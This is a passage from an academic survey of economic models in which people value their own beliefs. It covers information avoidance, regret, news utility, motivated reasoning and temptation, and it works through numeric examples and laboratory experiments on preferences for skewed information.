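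Caplin and Dean (2015) instead use data on how often an agent takes each action in each state. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, the three assumptions place no extra restrictions on these data either, but in 2017 it was still unknown whether they were enough to identify a unique cost. These data still don't distinguish effort from dread, because both can enter as the same cost.

### Regret over a past choice

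Wang (2023) observes in *Essays on Decision Theory and Information Economics* that people often avoid information after making a choice but would accept the same information if they had not made the choice. He cites research suggesting that consumers may avoid learning about products they considered but did not buy. In his model, information helps the agent with later choices but may also reveal that an earlier one was a mistake.

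For example, a shopper is choosing between two phones. One is better by 10 units, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Before she buys, a review that identifies the better phone is worth 5 units to her, because without it she would choose wrongly half the time. After she buys, the review cannot improve her choice, and there is a 50% chance she will learn from it that she has lost 10 units. If her regret is half the size of the loss, the review causes her 2.5 units of regret on average. She will still read it if it also contains advice worth 3 units for later purchases, but not if the advice is worth 2.

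The shopper feels no regret until the other phone seems better, and then feels more as she becomes surer of it. The negative of her regret is therefore a concave function of her belief, which an observer might mistake for anxiety. Wang separates the two motives by also observing the agent's choices among sets of menus. She wants fewer options at the start, because each one she gives up is something to regret, and more options later, when she will be better informed. Wang proves that these choices identify all the model's parameters.

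Comparing people before and after a purchase is suggestive, but owning a phone could also make a person care which phone she believes is better. A more informative test would let one person choose a phone and give another the same phone by lottery, because both would own it but only the first would have a decision to regret.

### Gains and losses from news

Some people have feelings about their beliefs that a function of the final belief cannot represent. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) builds on a model by Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) in which an agent enjoys good news and dislikes bad news when it arrives. The feeling depends on the change in her expectations, and therefore on her prior as well as her posterior. Duraj and He assume that it grows less than proportionally with the size of the change, so two small disappointments hurt more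 than one of the same total size.

Suppose candidate A will win a debate if she gets through both halves without a blunder, and has an even chance of doing so in each. Otherwise candidate B wins. A supporter of each can watch the debate or read the result the next morning. A rise of x in the chance of the preferred result is worth √x to either supporter, and an equal fall is worth −2√x. A's chance of winning starts at 0.25, and if the first half goes well it rises to 0.5. The expected utilities are:

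| Supporter | Watching | Reading the result |
|---|---|---|
| Of A | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Of B | −0.43 | −0.06 |

Duraj and He prove that, in debates of this form, B's supporter always prefers to wait for the result, because watching would break the bad news into pieces. A's supporter prefers to watch if losses do not weigh too much more than gains, because A's good news comes in small pieces and any bad news comes all at once. In their example, a job applicant would hear good news on any weekday but bad news only on Friday, so she filters her email until Friday evening to avoid a week of small disappointments.

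Watching a contest and waiting for the result both end with certainty about who won. Someone who cares only about her final belief would be indifferent between them, so a strict preference for one shows that she also cares about how her beliefs change along the way.

This model can also reproduce the preferences of Eliaz and Spiegler's patient, who wants full information when she is confident of her health and avoids it when she fears she is ill. Let p be her prior probability of being healthy, and give her the same feelings about news as the two supporters. Full information is worth

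p√(1 − p) − 2(1 − p)√p = √(p(1 − p)) · (√p − 2√(1 − p)),

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. We can compare it with every other source by stretching a string over the graph of her utility at each prior, and another underneath it. Above about 0.95, no source is better for her than full information, and below about 0.27, none is worse. This is the reversal that no u(z) can produce.

### News that draws attention

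In *Information Gaps* (2018), Golman and Loewenstein make utility depend on both what a person believes about each question and how much attention she pays to it. News about a subject makes her think about it more, especially if the news is surprising. She may therefore avoid news about an unpleasant subject even if she does not particularly fear the result.

In a simplified version, a patient's utility is her attention to an illness multiplied by her feeling about it, which is −z, where z is her probability of having it. Before a test, z is 0.2. If she gives the illness 1 unit of attention without the test and 2 units after it, whatever the result, her utility is −0.2 without the test and −0.4 on average with it, so she refuses every test. For someone with a 0.2 chance of winning a prize, a feeling of +z about it and the same levels of attention, news about the prize would raise average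 utility from 0.2 to 0.4, so this person welcomes any such news. Both people's feelings are linear in probability, which would make them indifferent to information in the basic model.

Whether a person consults any source can thus show whether she finds the subject pleasant. Her choice between two sources that attract the same attention cannot show this, because the linear terms still cancel. An observer could test whether a patient declines information to keep her mind off her illness by offering her a leaflet about it that contains nothing new. A patient whose utility depends only on her beliefs would not mind reading the leaflet, since it would not change them, but one who wants to keep her mind off the illness would avoid it.

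### Eliaz and Spiegler's objections to prior-dependent utility

Eliaz and Spiegler considered replacing u(z) with u(p, z), which depends on both the prior and the posterior. They saw that this could explain the behavior of the patient and the manager, but raised three objections to it.

They object that choices would still not reveal which beliefs the agent prefers. This is true if u(p, z) can be any function, but u(z) has the same problem, so the objection is no reason to prefer the simpler model. Restricting the shape of u(p, z) can also avoid the problem, and the choices of the two supporters in the debate do reveal which side each is on.

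The restriction to diminishing sensitivity makes this possible. Duraj and He also use a quadratic function whose slope is bounded. If A's supporter has feelings of that form, we could add to her utility a large multiple of any change in B's chance of winning. Her choices would stay the same, because these changes average to zero, but she would now enjoy news that favoured B. However, her pleasure would grow more than in proportion to B's gain, which diminishing sensitivity rules out. An observer who infers which side she is on therefore relies on that assumption as well as on her choices.

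Their next objection is that today's prior is yesterday's posterior. If yesterday's belief affects today's feelings, it is hard to see why earlier beliefs should not. Duraj and He avoid this regress by starting from a given prior and adding up the feelings from each period's change in belief, but their predictions then depend on what counts as a period. A patient who reads half of a letter before lunch and the rest afterwards may receive one piece of news or two. We would need evidence about how people divide up news to apply the model confidently outside a laboratory.

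Finally, they argue that the extension loses explanatory power, because no experiment can reveal how an agent ranks the same posterior reached from two different priors. This is the strongest of the three objections for a single choice of source, since nobody can choose her prior. If u(p, z) may be a different function at every prior, the model fits the patient's reversal only because it could fit almost any reversal.

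The objection is weaker when information arrives in stages. When the agent chooses an early source, she also chooses a lottery over the beliefs she will hold when later news arrives. Her choice between watching a debate and reading the result is therefore evidence about how she compares feelings at different priors. A specific theory also makes predictions across priors. For example, the patient with square-root feelings must switch from refusing full information to accepting it at a prior of exactly 0.8.

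### Misreading the evidence

The remaining assumption is Bayesian updating. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* examines when more information still helps an agent who distorts the Bayesian posterior in some fixed way. The answer depends on whether we judge her actions by the Bayesian belief or by her own.

In one of its examples, two states are equally likely. Acting pays 20 in state 1 and −30 in state 2, and not acting pays nothing, so the agent should act only if her probability of state 1 is above 0.6. A source should raise her probability of state 1 to 9/16 with probability 8/9, and otherwise lower it to 0. A Bayesian would never act after consulting this source. An agent who overreacts might reach 5/8 instead of 9/16. She would then act and lose 1.67 on average, so she would be better off without the source.

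An agent who underreacts to information can do better with a garbling of a source than with the source itself. Suppose her belief always moves only half as far as it should. The source sends one of three equally likely reports, which should move her belief from 1/2 to 0, 5/8 or 7/8. The garbling merges the last two reports into one that should move it to 3/4. The merged report moves her to 5/8, so she correctly acts, and her average payoff is 5. With the original source, the middle report moves her only to 9/16, so she fails to act on it and her average payoff is 4.58.

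Among rules that distort beliefs in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts, by the Bayesian standard, and is always strictly useful for some decision. But an agent who judges by her own distorted beliefs may not see any harm. If she moves halfway, for example, more information never seems worse to her. Only someone who knew about this habit, either the agent herself or someone choosing for her, would choose the garbling. If she refuses sources for this reason, she should, unlike the anxious patient, accept them when a trusted adviser offers to work out the probabilities or when she has no decision to make.

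### Choosing what to believe

A person may distort her beliefs because she likes the result. In Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), agents benefit from optimism but make worse decisions because of it, and they hold the beliefs that best balance these two effects. In one application, people are too optimistic about the economy and therefore save too little. They do not know that their beliefs are biased.

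In *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026) ask whether such agents benefit from information. They model the agent as two selves. The first sees the report, forms the Bayesian posterior, and then chooses what the second will believe. The second treats that belief as correct and chooses the action that seems best given it. Both selves receive the same utility, which may depend on the action, the state and the chosen belief.

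If the first self can choose any belief, more information never makes the agent worse off. The proof pairs each belief with an action that is optimal for someone who holds it, and treats the pair as a single action. The same pairs are available whatever the report, and each has a fixed payoff in each state, so the first self faces an ordinary decision problem and Blackwell's theorem applies. Intuitively, if a report is upsetting, she can still choose the belief and action she would have chosen without it.

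Their main example is a patient whose health is equally likely to be decent or poor. Surgery gives her a payoff of 2/3 in either state. A minor treatment gives her 1 if her health is decent and 0 if it is poor. She also gets √z − √0.5 from believing that her health is decent with probability z. The table compares a Bayesian patient with two who can choose their beliefs. One follows Brunnermeier and Parker's rule that nobody can believe in a state the evidence has excluded, and the other can believe anything.

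| Patient | No test | 99.9% accurate test | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Cannot believe what evidence excludes | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Can believe anything | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The Bayesian patient refuses both tests. The second patient welcomes an almost perfect test but refuses a perfect one. After a bad result from the almost perfect test, she can still believe that her health is decent with probability 2/3, the highest belief at which she is willing to have surgery, whereas a bad result from the perfect test would force her to believe the worst. Deimen and Rivera Mora prove that an agent with this constraint always benefits from better information as long as every report remains possible in every state.

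More generally, they represent the agent's constraint by the set of beliefs she can hold at each Bayesian posterior. They prove that more information never hurts her in any decision problem, including those where she cares about her beliefs themselves, if and only if ruling out states never removes a belief from that set. For example, the condition holds if she can believe anything that doesn't dismiss a state that is still possible. It fails under Bayesian updating, which allows her to hold only the posterior itself. It also fails if her belief must lie between the Bayesian posterior and a fixed belief.

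A report can rule out states but can never bring back a state that the agent has already ruled out. Under the condition, any belief and action available to her before a report are therefore still available after every report. The condition is enough because keeping that belief and action would give her the same utility on average as before. It is also necessary because, if some report would take away a belief she could otherwise hold, she will refuse the source when she cares only about holding that belief.

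The condition covers all decision problems, so an agent who violates it may still welcome every source in a particular problem. If a patient can distort her beliefs only towards good health, and she wants to believe she is healthy, the constraint never stops her from doing what she wants, so she behaves like someone who can believe anything.

Refusing a source can therefore reveal a limit on self-deception as well as a preference over beliefs. Deimen and Rivera Mora conclude that, in their model, anyone who avoids information must face some limit on what she can believe. More important for an observer, an agent who accepts every source may still care about her beliefs. The third patient in the table cares about her beliefs exactly as much as the Bayesian one does, yet she never refuses a test. If p is the Bayesian probability that her health is decent, her expected utility is the larger of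 0.776 and p + 0.293. A patient with no feelings about her beliefs would choose the same sources if she had one treatment that always gave her a utility of 0.776, and another that gave her 1.293 in decent health and 0.293 in poor health.

Her choice of treatment could still distinguish her from a patient without such feelings. Suppose a report leaves the Bayesian probability of decent health at 0.6. Surgery then has an expected value of 0.67, compared with 0.6 for the minor treatment, but she persuades herself that she is certainly in decent health and chooses the minor treatment.

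## Choices that reveal more about preferences over beliefs

An observer who sees only choices among sources cannot tell which beliefs an agent would rather hold, because every source leaves the agent's average belief at the prior. One remedy is to let the agent choose the prior as well. For example, Ann's utility over beliefs is 2z − z² and Ben's is −z², where z is the believed probability of state 1. They would pick the same source at every prior, but a choice between priors can distinguish them. Each chooses whether a draw will select state 1 with a 0.6 chance or an even chance, and hears nothing about the result for a month. During that month, each one's belief equals the chance they chose. Ann values the 0.6 chance at 0.84 and the even chance at 0.75, so she chooses 0.6. Ben values them at −0.36 and −0.25, so he chooses the even chance.

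A choice between different odds of state 1 reveals a person's preferences over beliefs only if the person has no stake in the state itself. Otherwise, someone who picks the higher odds may want to spend a month believing in state 1, or may want state 1 to come about.

### Choices between priors

Economists model these choices as two-stage lotteries. The first stage determines the belief the agent holds while it waits, and the second determines the state, with the odds given by that belief. A prior and a source together make up one such lottery. When the patient in the earlier examples chooses only among tests, the two stages always combine to a 0.2 chance of illness, but when the patient chooses between priors, this overall chance can differ between the options.

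Kreps and Porteus began this line of work in *Temporal resolution of uncertainty and dynamic choice theory* (1978). In the two-stage version of their approach, the agent first replaces each second-stage lottery with the sure outcome it finds equally good, then values the first stage as a lottery over those sure outcomes. Such an agent may care whether it learns the result early or late, even if it can't act on the news. Eliaz and Spiegler accept that someone who always prefers more accurate sources can equally be described as preferring early news, and say that their own results apply to Kreps and Porteus's framework to that extent.

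*Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* (Dillenberger and Raymond, 2020) studies a different family of agents, who get utility from the outcome, from the shift between their prior and the belief they hold while waiting, and from the later shift between that belief and certainty. Suppose a high and a low prize are equally likely, and a report moves the chance of the high one to 3/4 or 1/4. The agent may have feelings about the shift from 1/2, and then about the final shift to 0 or 1. In Caplin and Leahy's model of anxiety, these feelings depend only on the belief at the end of each shift, which gives a single function u(z), while in Kőszegi and Rabin's model they depend on both the starting and ending beliefs.

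Choices across priors can show which of these models fits. If only the belief after the report matters, the agent obeys the independence axiom for all two-stage lotteries. If changes in belief matter, it needs to obey the axiom only among lotteries with the same overall odds. Dillenberger and Raymond also prove that an agent must care about changes in its beliefs, not just their levels, if it is indifferent between hearing everything now and hearing everything later but strictly prefers either to hearing it in stages.

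When only the belief after the report matters, we can say exactly what the new choices add. The agent can now have any belief z for certain, by taking odds of z and no report, so an observer can rank any two beliefs. Mixtures of these options reveal how far apart they are. But each option brings the state along with the belief. If state 1 is worth k to the agent whatever it believes, the observer recovers only the sum

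w(z) = kz + u(z),

up to a choice of scale and an added constant.

Suppose state 1 is winning a prize. Ben wants to win, which is worth 1 to him, but the winner has to give a speech, and dreading it while he waits lowers his utility by z². His total expected utility is therefore z − z². Carla does not care who wins but enjoys the suspense, which gives her the same utility, z − z².

| Option | Ben's value from the prize | Ben's dread | Carla's suspense | Total for each |
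|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain win | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance, no news | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even chance, immediate result | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 chance, no news | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Certain loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben and Carla make the same choices among all odds and all information sources. Both would even give up a certain win for a 50% chance of winning, Ben because this cuts his dread by three quarters while only halving his chance of winning, and Carla because a certain win would give her no suspense.

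Dillenberger and Raymond recognise this problem. They note that utility can, to some extent, be assigned either to an outcome or to beliefs about it, and they settle the assignment with a common convention that a belief which does not change adds no utility. They say this completely separates preferences over outcomes from preferences over beliefs. But the convention gives the wrong answer for Ben. If he is certain of winning from the start, his belief never changes, so the convention attributes the whole value of that option to the prize. That value is zero, and so is the value of certain loss, which implies that he does not care whether he wins. No choice in this setting could reveal the mistake, because Dillenberger and Raymond prove that every preference in their family has a description that obeys the convention.

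The data are fairly easy to collect when the states are prizes, because an experimenter can set both the odds and the reports. They are much harder to collect when the states are health or ability. A patient can sometimes change her risk of illness, but not over the whole range from 0 to 1, and rarely without also changing her costs and comfort.

### Wanting a state and wanting to believe in it

Let f(s, z) be an agent's utility when the state is s and the agent assigns probability z to state 1. The agent wants state 1 to hold if f(1, z) is greater than f(2, z), meaning that it prefers to be in state 1 when its belief stays the same. It wants to believe in state 1 if f(s, z) rises with z, meaning that it prefers to be more confident of state 1 when the state stays the same. Ben wants to win but does not want to believe that he will.

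Among all the occasions on which a Bayesian with a correct prior gives state 1 a probability of 0.7, it holds 70% of the time. Its expected utility at belief z is therefore

z · f(1, z) + (1 − z) · f(2, z),

and choices between priors and sources reveal only this average. To measure the two parts we need an option that moves the belief without moving the state, or moves the state without moving the belief.

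The philosopher Robert Nozick described something close to the first in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine would give a person any experiences she liked. She might seem to be writing a great novel while floating in a tank, and once inside she would not know she was there. Nozick thought we would decline to use it because we care about actually doing things.

Suppose a writer has a 0.2 chance of producing a great novel and knows it. In the machine she would have no chance of producing one but would be certain that she had. If the novel is worth k to her and her belief is worth u(z), she declines when

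0.2k > u(1) − u(0.2).

If she would enjoy the belief, declining shows that the novel also matters to her for its own sake, and puts a lower limit on how much it matters. The belief may still be worth something to her.

The machine is an imperfect test because it changes the state as well as the belief. A better test would be a pill, taken after she sends the novel to her publisher, that would convince her it was great and have no other effect. The novel's quality would then be the same whether or not she took the pill, so k would cancel and she would take it if u(1) were greater than u(0.2). A pill could also distinguish Ben's preferences from Carla's. Suppose both know they have lost the prize, and are offered a pill that would make them believe for a month that they have an even chance of winning. Carla accepts and gains 0.25, while Ben refuses because he would lose 0.25 to dread.

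The argument so far assumes that f is the sum of a value for the state and a value for the belief. If it isn't, even a refusal of the pill can be misleading. For example, a writer might enjoy confidence in a great novel but hate the thought of false confidence in a poor one. She could refuse the pill even though she longed for good news that was true.

No ordinary information source can do what the pill does. An agent who remembers taking the pill and reasons correctly will discount the certainty it produces, so it works only on someone who forgets taking it or misjudges how much evidence her conviction provides.

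### Agents that misread reports

Eliaz and Spiegler give an example with this property, in which an agent treats every report as conclusive. A less accurate source can therefore make her more likely to believe the state is 1 without changing the state.

Set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1. A source is then worth exactly the chance that it reports state 1. Suppose her prior is 0.25 and u(0.25) is 0.5. One source always reports state 1 when it holds and also reports it a third of the time when it does not. The chance of this report is

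0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5,

so she is indifferent between consulting this source and consulting none. An observer who finds this indifference learns that u(0.25) is 0.5. If she also has a stake in the state, it adds the same amount to both options and cancels. The choice therefore measures her utility from the belief alone, which choices between priors could not do.

Eliaz and Spiegler assert that an indifferent source of this kind exists at every prior, for any continuous u that rises from 0 to 1. They allow only sources that are correct at least half the time in each state, however, and with that restriction the claim is false. Let a and b be the source's accuracies in states 1 and 2. The chance of a report of state 1 is

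p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

This chance is lowest, at p/2, when a is 1/2 and b is 1, and highest, at (1 + p)/2, when a is 1 and b is 1/2. At a prior of 0.25, it must therefore be between 0.125 and 0.625. An agent with u(z) = z² gets a utility of 0.0625 from her current belief, so she strictly prefers every permitted source to having no source. The observer learns that u(0.25) is below 0.125 but not its exact value. For this agent, the observer can't find the exact utility at any prior below 0.5.

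Removing the restriction solves the problem, because the observer can then offer a device that ignores the state and reports state 1 with any probability t. The agent will believe the report anyway, so he adjusts t until she is indifferent between the device and having belief p, and then u(p) = t. Economists measure the utility of money in the same way, by finding the chance of a large prize that someone values as much as a smaller sum for certain. The device also tests the assumption about how she updates, since this agent would pay for a higher t and a Bayesian would not care which t she got.

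The method requires the observer to know what the agent will believe after each report. If an agent with a prior of 0.25 moved only halfway towards certainty after a report of state 1, her belief would be 0.625, and the observer would be wrong to record it as 1. The example also requires, oddly, that the agent know a source's error rates well enough when she chooses it to work out how often it will give each report, but ignore them completely afterwards.

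### Bets that carry information

Another approach keeps the assumption of Bayesian updating and observes choices in which the amount paid also reveals information. Suppose a patient chooses between two sealed envelopes. One contains £10 whether she is healthy or ill. The other contains £10.01 if she is healthy and £10 if she is ill. The second never pays less, but opening it tells her whether she is ill. If she takes the first, she gives up a possible penny to remain ignorant, and the observer can raise the extra payment until she changes her mind.

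In 2017, Yucheng Liang developed a general theory of such choices, called information-dependent expected utility. The agent chooses among acts, which are bets that assign an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each state. The agent's utility from an outcome may depend on what it learns about the state from that outcome. In a special case, utility is the sum of a part that depends on consumption and a part that depends on information. Liang shows that in this case, choices identify the agent's subjective probabilities.

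The sum helps the observer work out the patient's prior probability of being healthy. Suppose two bets both reveal her health. The first pays £20 if she is healthy and £10 if she is ill, and the second pays £10 if she is healthy and £50 if she is ill. She learns the same thing from either, so any feelings about learning it cancel. Choosing the second bet means giving up £10 if she is healthy to gain £40 if she is ill. If she values each pound equally and is indifferent between the bets, her prior probability of being healthy must be 0.8. Once the observer knows this prior, he can use the envelopes to express the value of information in pounds.

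This inference fails if the agent, like the woman whose husband was ill, values money more in one state than in the other. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) generalises the drug-trial solution to any event in which the agent has no stake once the state is known. He compares the method to econometricians' use of instrumental variables and says its appeal is the freedom to choose a convenient proxy.

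In *Preference for Knowledge*, Rommeswinkel, Chang and Hsu (2023) use a version of Savage's theory in which the agent learns something about which event has happened from the outcome it receives. They find that valuing this knowledge conflicts with several of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some state, the size of that payment should not affect which bet the agent prefers.

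A small example shows why the principle fails. Suppose states A, B and C are equally likely. A varied bet pays £1 in A and £3 in B, a flat bet pays £2.10 in both, and the two bets pay the same in C. The agent values each pound equally and would pay 10p for each additional group of states that the payment lets her tell apart. If both bets pay £1 in C, either payment sorts the states into two groups, so she prefers the flat bet, which pays about 7p more on average. If both pay £2.10 in C, she learns nothing from the flat bet's payment but can identify the state from the varied bet's, which is worth 20p to her. She therefore prefers the varied bet, although only the payment in C, which is the same for both bets, has changed. Rommeswinkel and colleagues regard this as a criticism of the view that rational choice must satisfy Savage's axioms.

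They replace the axioms with weaker ones under which the agent maximises expected utility plus a value that depends on which states the payments distinguish. They also characterise a case in which this value includes a cost of processing information, proportional to entropy. They accept that the agent may want this knowledge of the state either for later decisions or out of personal interest, so a positive value does not show which reason applies.

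Neither theory recovers the missing ranking of beliefs. The patient learns from the payments as from any other report, so a term that is linear in the patient's posterior still has the same average under every bet. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, credits Liang as well as Eliaz and Spiegler with showing that such choices cannot identify which beliefs are preferred. The question hardly applies in the theory of Rommeswinkel and colleagues, since the agent values the sorting as a whole rather than any particular piece of news. These data do provide a price for knowledge and, when utility has the right form, the agent's prior.

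The data are also hard to collect outside a laboratory. Whoever pays the patient must know her health, and she must have no other way of learning it. She must also notice a one-penny difference in the payment and understand what it means.

### Contingent menus

Salonia drops the assumption of Bayesian updating, but in a more structured way than Eliaz and Spiegler do. In his theory, the agent foresees that it will be tempted to read evidence as supporting the belief it enjoys most. An observer can detect this from what the agent would give up to restrict its later choices.

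In the theory, the agent picks a contingent menu at time 0, which is a rule that gives the probability of each menu of bets in each state. At time 1 the agent sees which menu it has received, and it learns about the state because some menus are more likely in some states than in others. At time 2 it chooses a bet from that menu, and the state determines what the bet pays.

Salonia's main example is an investor deciding whether to open her banking app. The market may be good, normal or bad, and she enjoys believing that it is good. If she opens the app, she learns either that the market is bad or only that it is not bad. She cannot explain away the first report, but after the second she will be tempted to think wishfully and act as if the market were certainly good. If she leaves the app closed, she learns nothing and cannot trade.

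Some invented numbers show how the temptation works. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and the app has ruled out a bad market. A fund gains 2 in a good market and loses 3 in a normal one, and holding cash pays 0. By Bayes' rule, each remaining state has a probability of 0.5, so the fund is worth −0.5 and she should hold. If the market were certainly good, the fund would be worth 2. In Salonia's formula, she picks the option with the highest sum of its true value and α times its value under the tempting belief. She then bears a cost of α times the highest value that any option has under that belief. The number α measures the strength of the temptation. Leaving aside her direct feelings about the news, which are the same in every row, the results are:

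| Temptation α | Choice when free to trade | Utility when free to trade | Utility if committed to holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Hold | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | Invest | −0.5 | 0 |

When α is 0.1, she resists, but resisting leaves her 0.2 worse off. When α is 1, she gives in and makes a bad investment. In both cases, she would pay to see the report and have an adviser or an algorithm hold the cash for her. A Bayesian investor would pay nothing for this arrangement, and an investor who merely dreaded the report would pay to avoid seeing it.

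The direction of the commitment reveals which belief tempts her. An investor who enjoyed believing that the market was normal would be tempted to hold. She should hold anyway, so she would not pay to be kept from the fund.

Salonia derives the formula from eight axioms, two of which are the most important. The first weakens independence. Suppose that under one contingent menu the option to invest appears only if the market is not bad, and under another it always appears. If a coin toss decides which contingent menu applies, seeing the option conveys different information than it would under either alone, so an agent that cares about news may reasonably change its ranking. Salonia therefore requires independence only for mixtures in which any menu shared by the two contingent menus conveys the same information under both.

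Under the second axiom, strategic rationality for best likelihood, the agent has no wish to restrict its choice if some option is best both under the correct belief and under the one it would most enjoy. Temptation therefore arises only when the two beliefs favor different options. Suppose the fund gained 2 in a good market and 1 in a normal one. The investor should buy it under either belief, so she would pay nothing to remove the option to hold. If ordinary independence also held, this axiom would rule out temptation altogether, and the agent would be a standard Bayesian.

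Salonia concludes that choices among contingent menus determine the agent's prior, the belief that tempts it whenever a given set of states remains possible, and the strength of the temptation (except where the agent already has its favourite news). He concludes that they also determine its utility over outcomes and information, up to a choice of scale and a single constant. If that were right, these choices would determine the linear term that Eliaz and Spiegler could not recover.

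The formula does not support this last claim. When all three states are equally likely at the start, the investor's feelings in Salonia's example add ω₁ times her probability of a good market and ω₂ times her probability of a normal one. This sum is linear in her Bayesian posterior, so its average at time 0 is the same for every contingent menu. The formula also adds her feelings about the tempting belief once and subtracts them once, so they cancel. An investor with weights of 20 and 1 therefore makes the same choices as one with weights of 2 and 1, although their utilities differ by more than scale and a constant. In general, adding a linear term to an agent's utility does not change the agent's choices if it leaves the agent's favourite beliefs unchanged.

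The investor's choices can reveal how she ranks certainty about each state of the market. If she is tempted to believe in a good market when it might be good or normal, and in a normal market when it might be normal or bad, then by Salonia's assumption she likes certainty of a good market best and certainty of a bad one least. Choices would then distinguish Ann from Ben, provided that each was tempted to distort the evidence. If α is zero, the investor always acts as a Bayesian, and Eliaz and Spiegler's result again applies in full.

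Salonia's theorem uses a complete ranking of all contingent menus, which nobody could collect, but a small part of that ranking might be enough for a test. Salonia suggests a test in which a donor decides how much of 10 units to give when only an uncertain share will reach the recipient. In the example, the best gift for a donor who expects a share e to arrive is 10 − 1/e. If the share is either 0.2 or 0.8 and a vague report leaves the donor expecting 0.5, he should give 8. If he enjoys believing that his gifts get through, he will be tempted to assume a share of 0.8 and give 8.75. The experimenter offers him the report along with a chance to commit in advance to a gift for each possible report. If he wants both the report and the commitment, he appears to expect that he will misread the report.

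This test can detect only people who foresee their own wishful thinking. Salonia cites evidence that most people who fail to stick to their plans are at least partly aware of it, but a donor who was sure of his own objectivity would see no reason to commit himself. A wish for commitment can also have other causes. An investor may know that she enjoys gambling, or that she overreacts to all news. Mildly bad news would distinguish an investor who overreacts from the one in Salonia's model. The overreacting investor would become too pessimistic and would pay to be kept from selling. Salonia's investor would still be tempted to believe in a good market, unless the news had ruled one out, and would pay to be kept from buying. But a third investor, who drifts towards optimism out of habit and takes no pleasure in it, would pay for the same restrictions as Salonia's investor. We can tell these two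 apart only by assuming that people distort evidence towards what they enjoy.

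## Experiments on demand for information that cannot affect decisions

A patient who refuses a test may dread the result, but she may also suspect that the result would matter, or expect to misread it. An experimenter can rule out some of these other explanations by fixing what a subject will be paid, giving her no decision to make after she sees the report, and telling her the truth a little later whichever source she picks. If she still strictly prefers one source to another, she cares what she believes while she waits, cares how she comes to believe it, or has made a mistake.

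### A hidden die and two boxes of balls

*Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, 2023) used this design in three laboratory experiments with 1,182 people. In the first, 700 people at the University of Michigan each held a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $10. The experimenter rolled a die that settled who had won, covered it with a cup, and left it there until the end of the session. Meanwhile, a computer that had the result gave each subject a clue. It drew a ball from one box if she had won and from another if she had lost, and showed her only the ball's colour.

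Two such boxes make up an information source, and each subject chose between two sources. The screen showed how often each colour would appear and what chance of winning it would imply, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. After seeing the ball, subjects waited about half an hour for the result. The experimenters also asked each subject how much money, from 1 to 50 cents, she would need to accept the source she had rejected. They averaged these sums, counting a sum as negative if the subject had chosen the less popular source, and called the result an information premium.

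Some of the choices were between sources that differed only in skew. A positively skewed source gives rare but strong good news, and a negatively skewed source gives rare but strong bad news. In one pair, the positively skewed source had a 0.25 chance of making the subject certain she had won and otherwise lowered her belief to 1/3. The negatively skewed source had a 0.25 chance of making her certain she had lost and otherwise raised her belief to 2/3. Both sources spread her beliefs around 0.5 by the same amount.

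If z is her belief that she has won, she prefers the positively skewed source when

0.25 · u(1) + 0.75 · u(1/3) > 0.25 · u(0) + 0.75 · u(2/3).

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives

u(1) − 3u(2/3) + 3u(1/3) − u(0) > 0.

The left side is zero for any linear or quadratic u. For example, the patient with utility −z² refuses every test but would be indifferent between these two. The choice shows whether u curves upwards more (or downwards less) as the belief in winning rises, which depends on its third derivative. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove a general version for pairs of sources with equal variance and opposite skew.

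Of the 78 subjects offered this pair, 79% chose the positively skewed source, and the average premium for it was 20.5 cents. In two other pairs the shares were 67% and 74%. Other subjects chose between a source and no information:

| Source | Possible beliefs in winning (chance of each) | Share choosing it over no information | Average premium (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1 (0.5) or 0 (0.5) | 70% | 7.6 |
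| Positively skewed, strong | 1 (0.25) or 0.33 (0.75) | 87% | 24.2 |
| Symmetric, strong | 0.79 (0.5) or 0.21 (0.5) | 81% | 16.3 |
| Negatively skewed, strong | 0.67 (0.75) or 0 (0.25) | 72% | 11.3 |
| Positively skewed, weak | 0.75 (0.2) or 0.44 (0.8) | 82% | 15.5 |
| Symmetric, weak | 0.63 (0.5) or 0.37 (0.5) | 75% | 13.8 |
| Negatively skewed, weak | 0.56 (0.8) or 0.25 (0.2) | 77% | 7.6 |

Most people wanted some information, so at a belief of 0.5 their u lay, on average, below the straight line joining its values at the two certainties. But 30% refused full information, while only 13% refused the strong positively skewed source. The sums were small, at most about 5% of the ticket's expected value of $5, though the wait was also short.

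In Eliaz and Spiegler's third example, a doctoral student chooses between two advisers. The tough one praises only good theses but also criticises some good ones, which makes him a positively skewed source. The lenient one is a negatively skewed source. Eliaz and Spiegler thought it natural to prefer the lenient adviser. Most of these subjects preferred the source that corresponds to the tough adviser, although its errors were much more frequent than those in the example.

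### Preferences of people who refuse full information

In the second experiment, 250 people each answered five questions, one of which counted. When the choice was between full information and none, 78% took full information. The experimenters then offered these people a positively skewed source and a symmetric source that was more informative in Blackwell's sense. About a third chose the positively skewed source. Neither source could affect a later decision, so if they chose deliberately, their u was concave somewhere.

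The 54 people who had refused full information chose between a positively skewed source and a less informative symmetric one. Someone with a concave u would take the less informative source, but only 44% did. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer that many people who avoid information would accept it if it were positively skewed. The experiment supports this inference only indirectly, because participants had to choose one of two informative sources.

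A single utility over beliefs can produce the behaviour they describe. Suppose a subject with a prior of 0.5 has

u(z) = z(1 − z)(0.6 − z).

Full information is then worth 0 to her, no information 0.025, the strong positively skewed source 0.044, and its negatively skewed mirror image −0.011. She therefore refuses full information and negatively skewed information but accepts positively skewed information.

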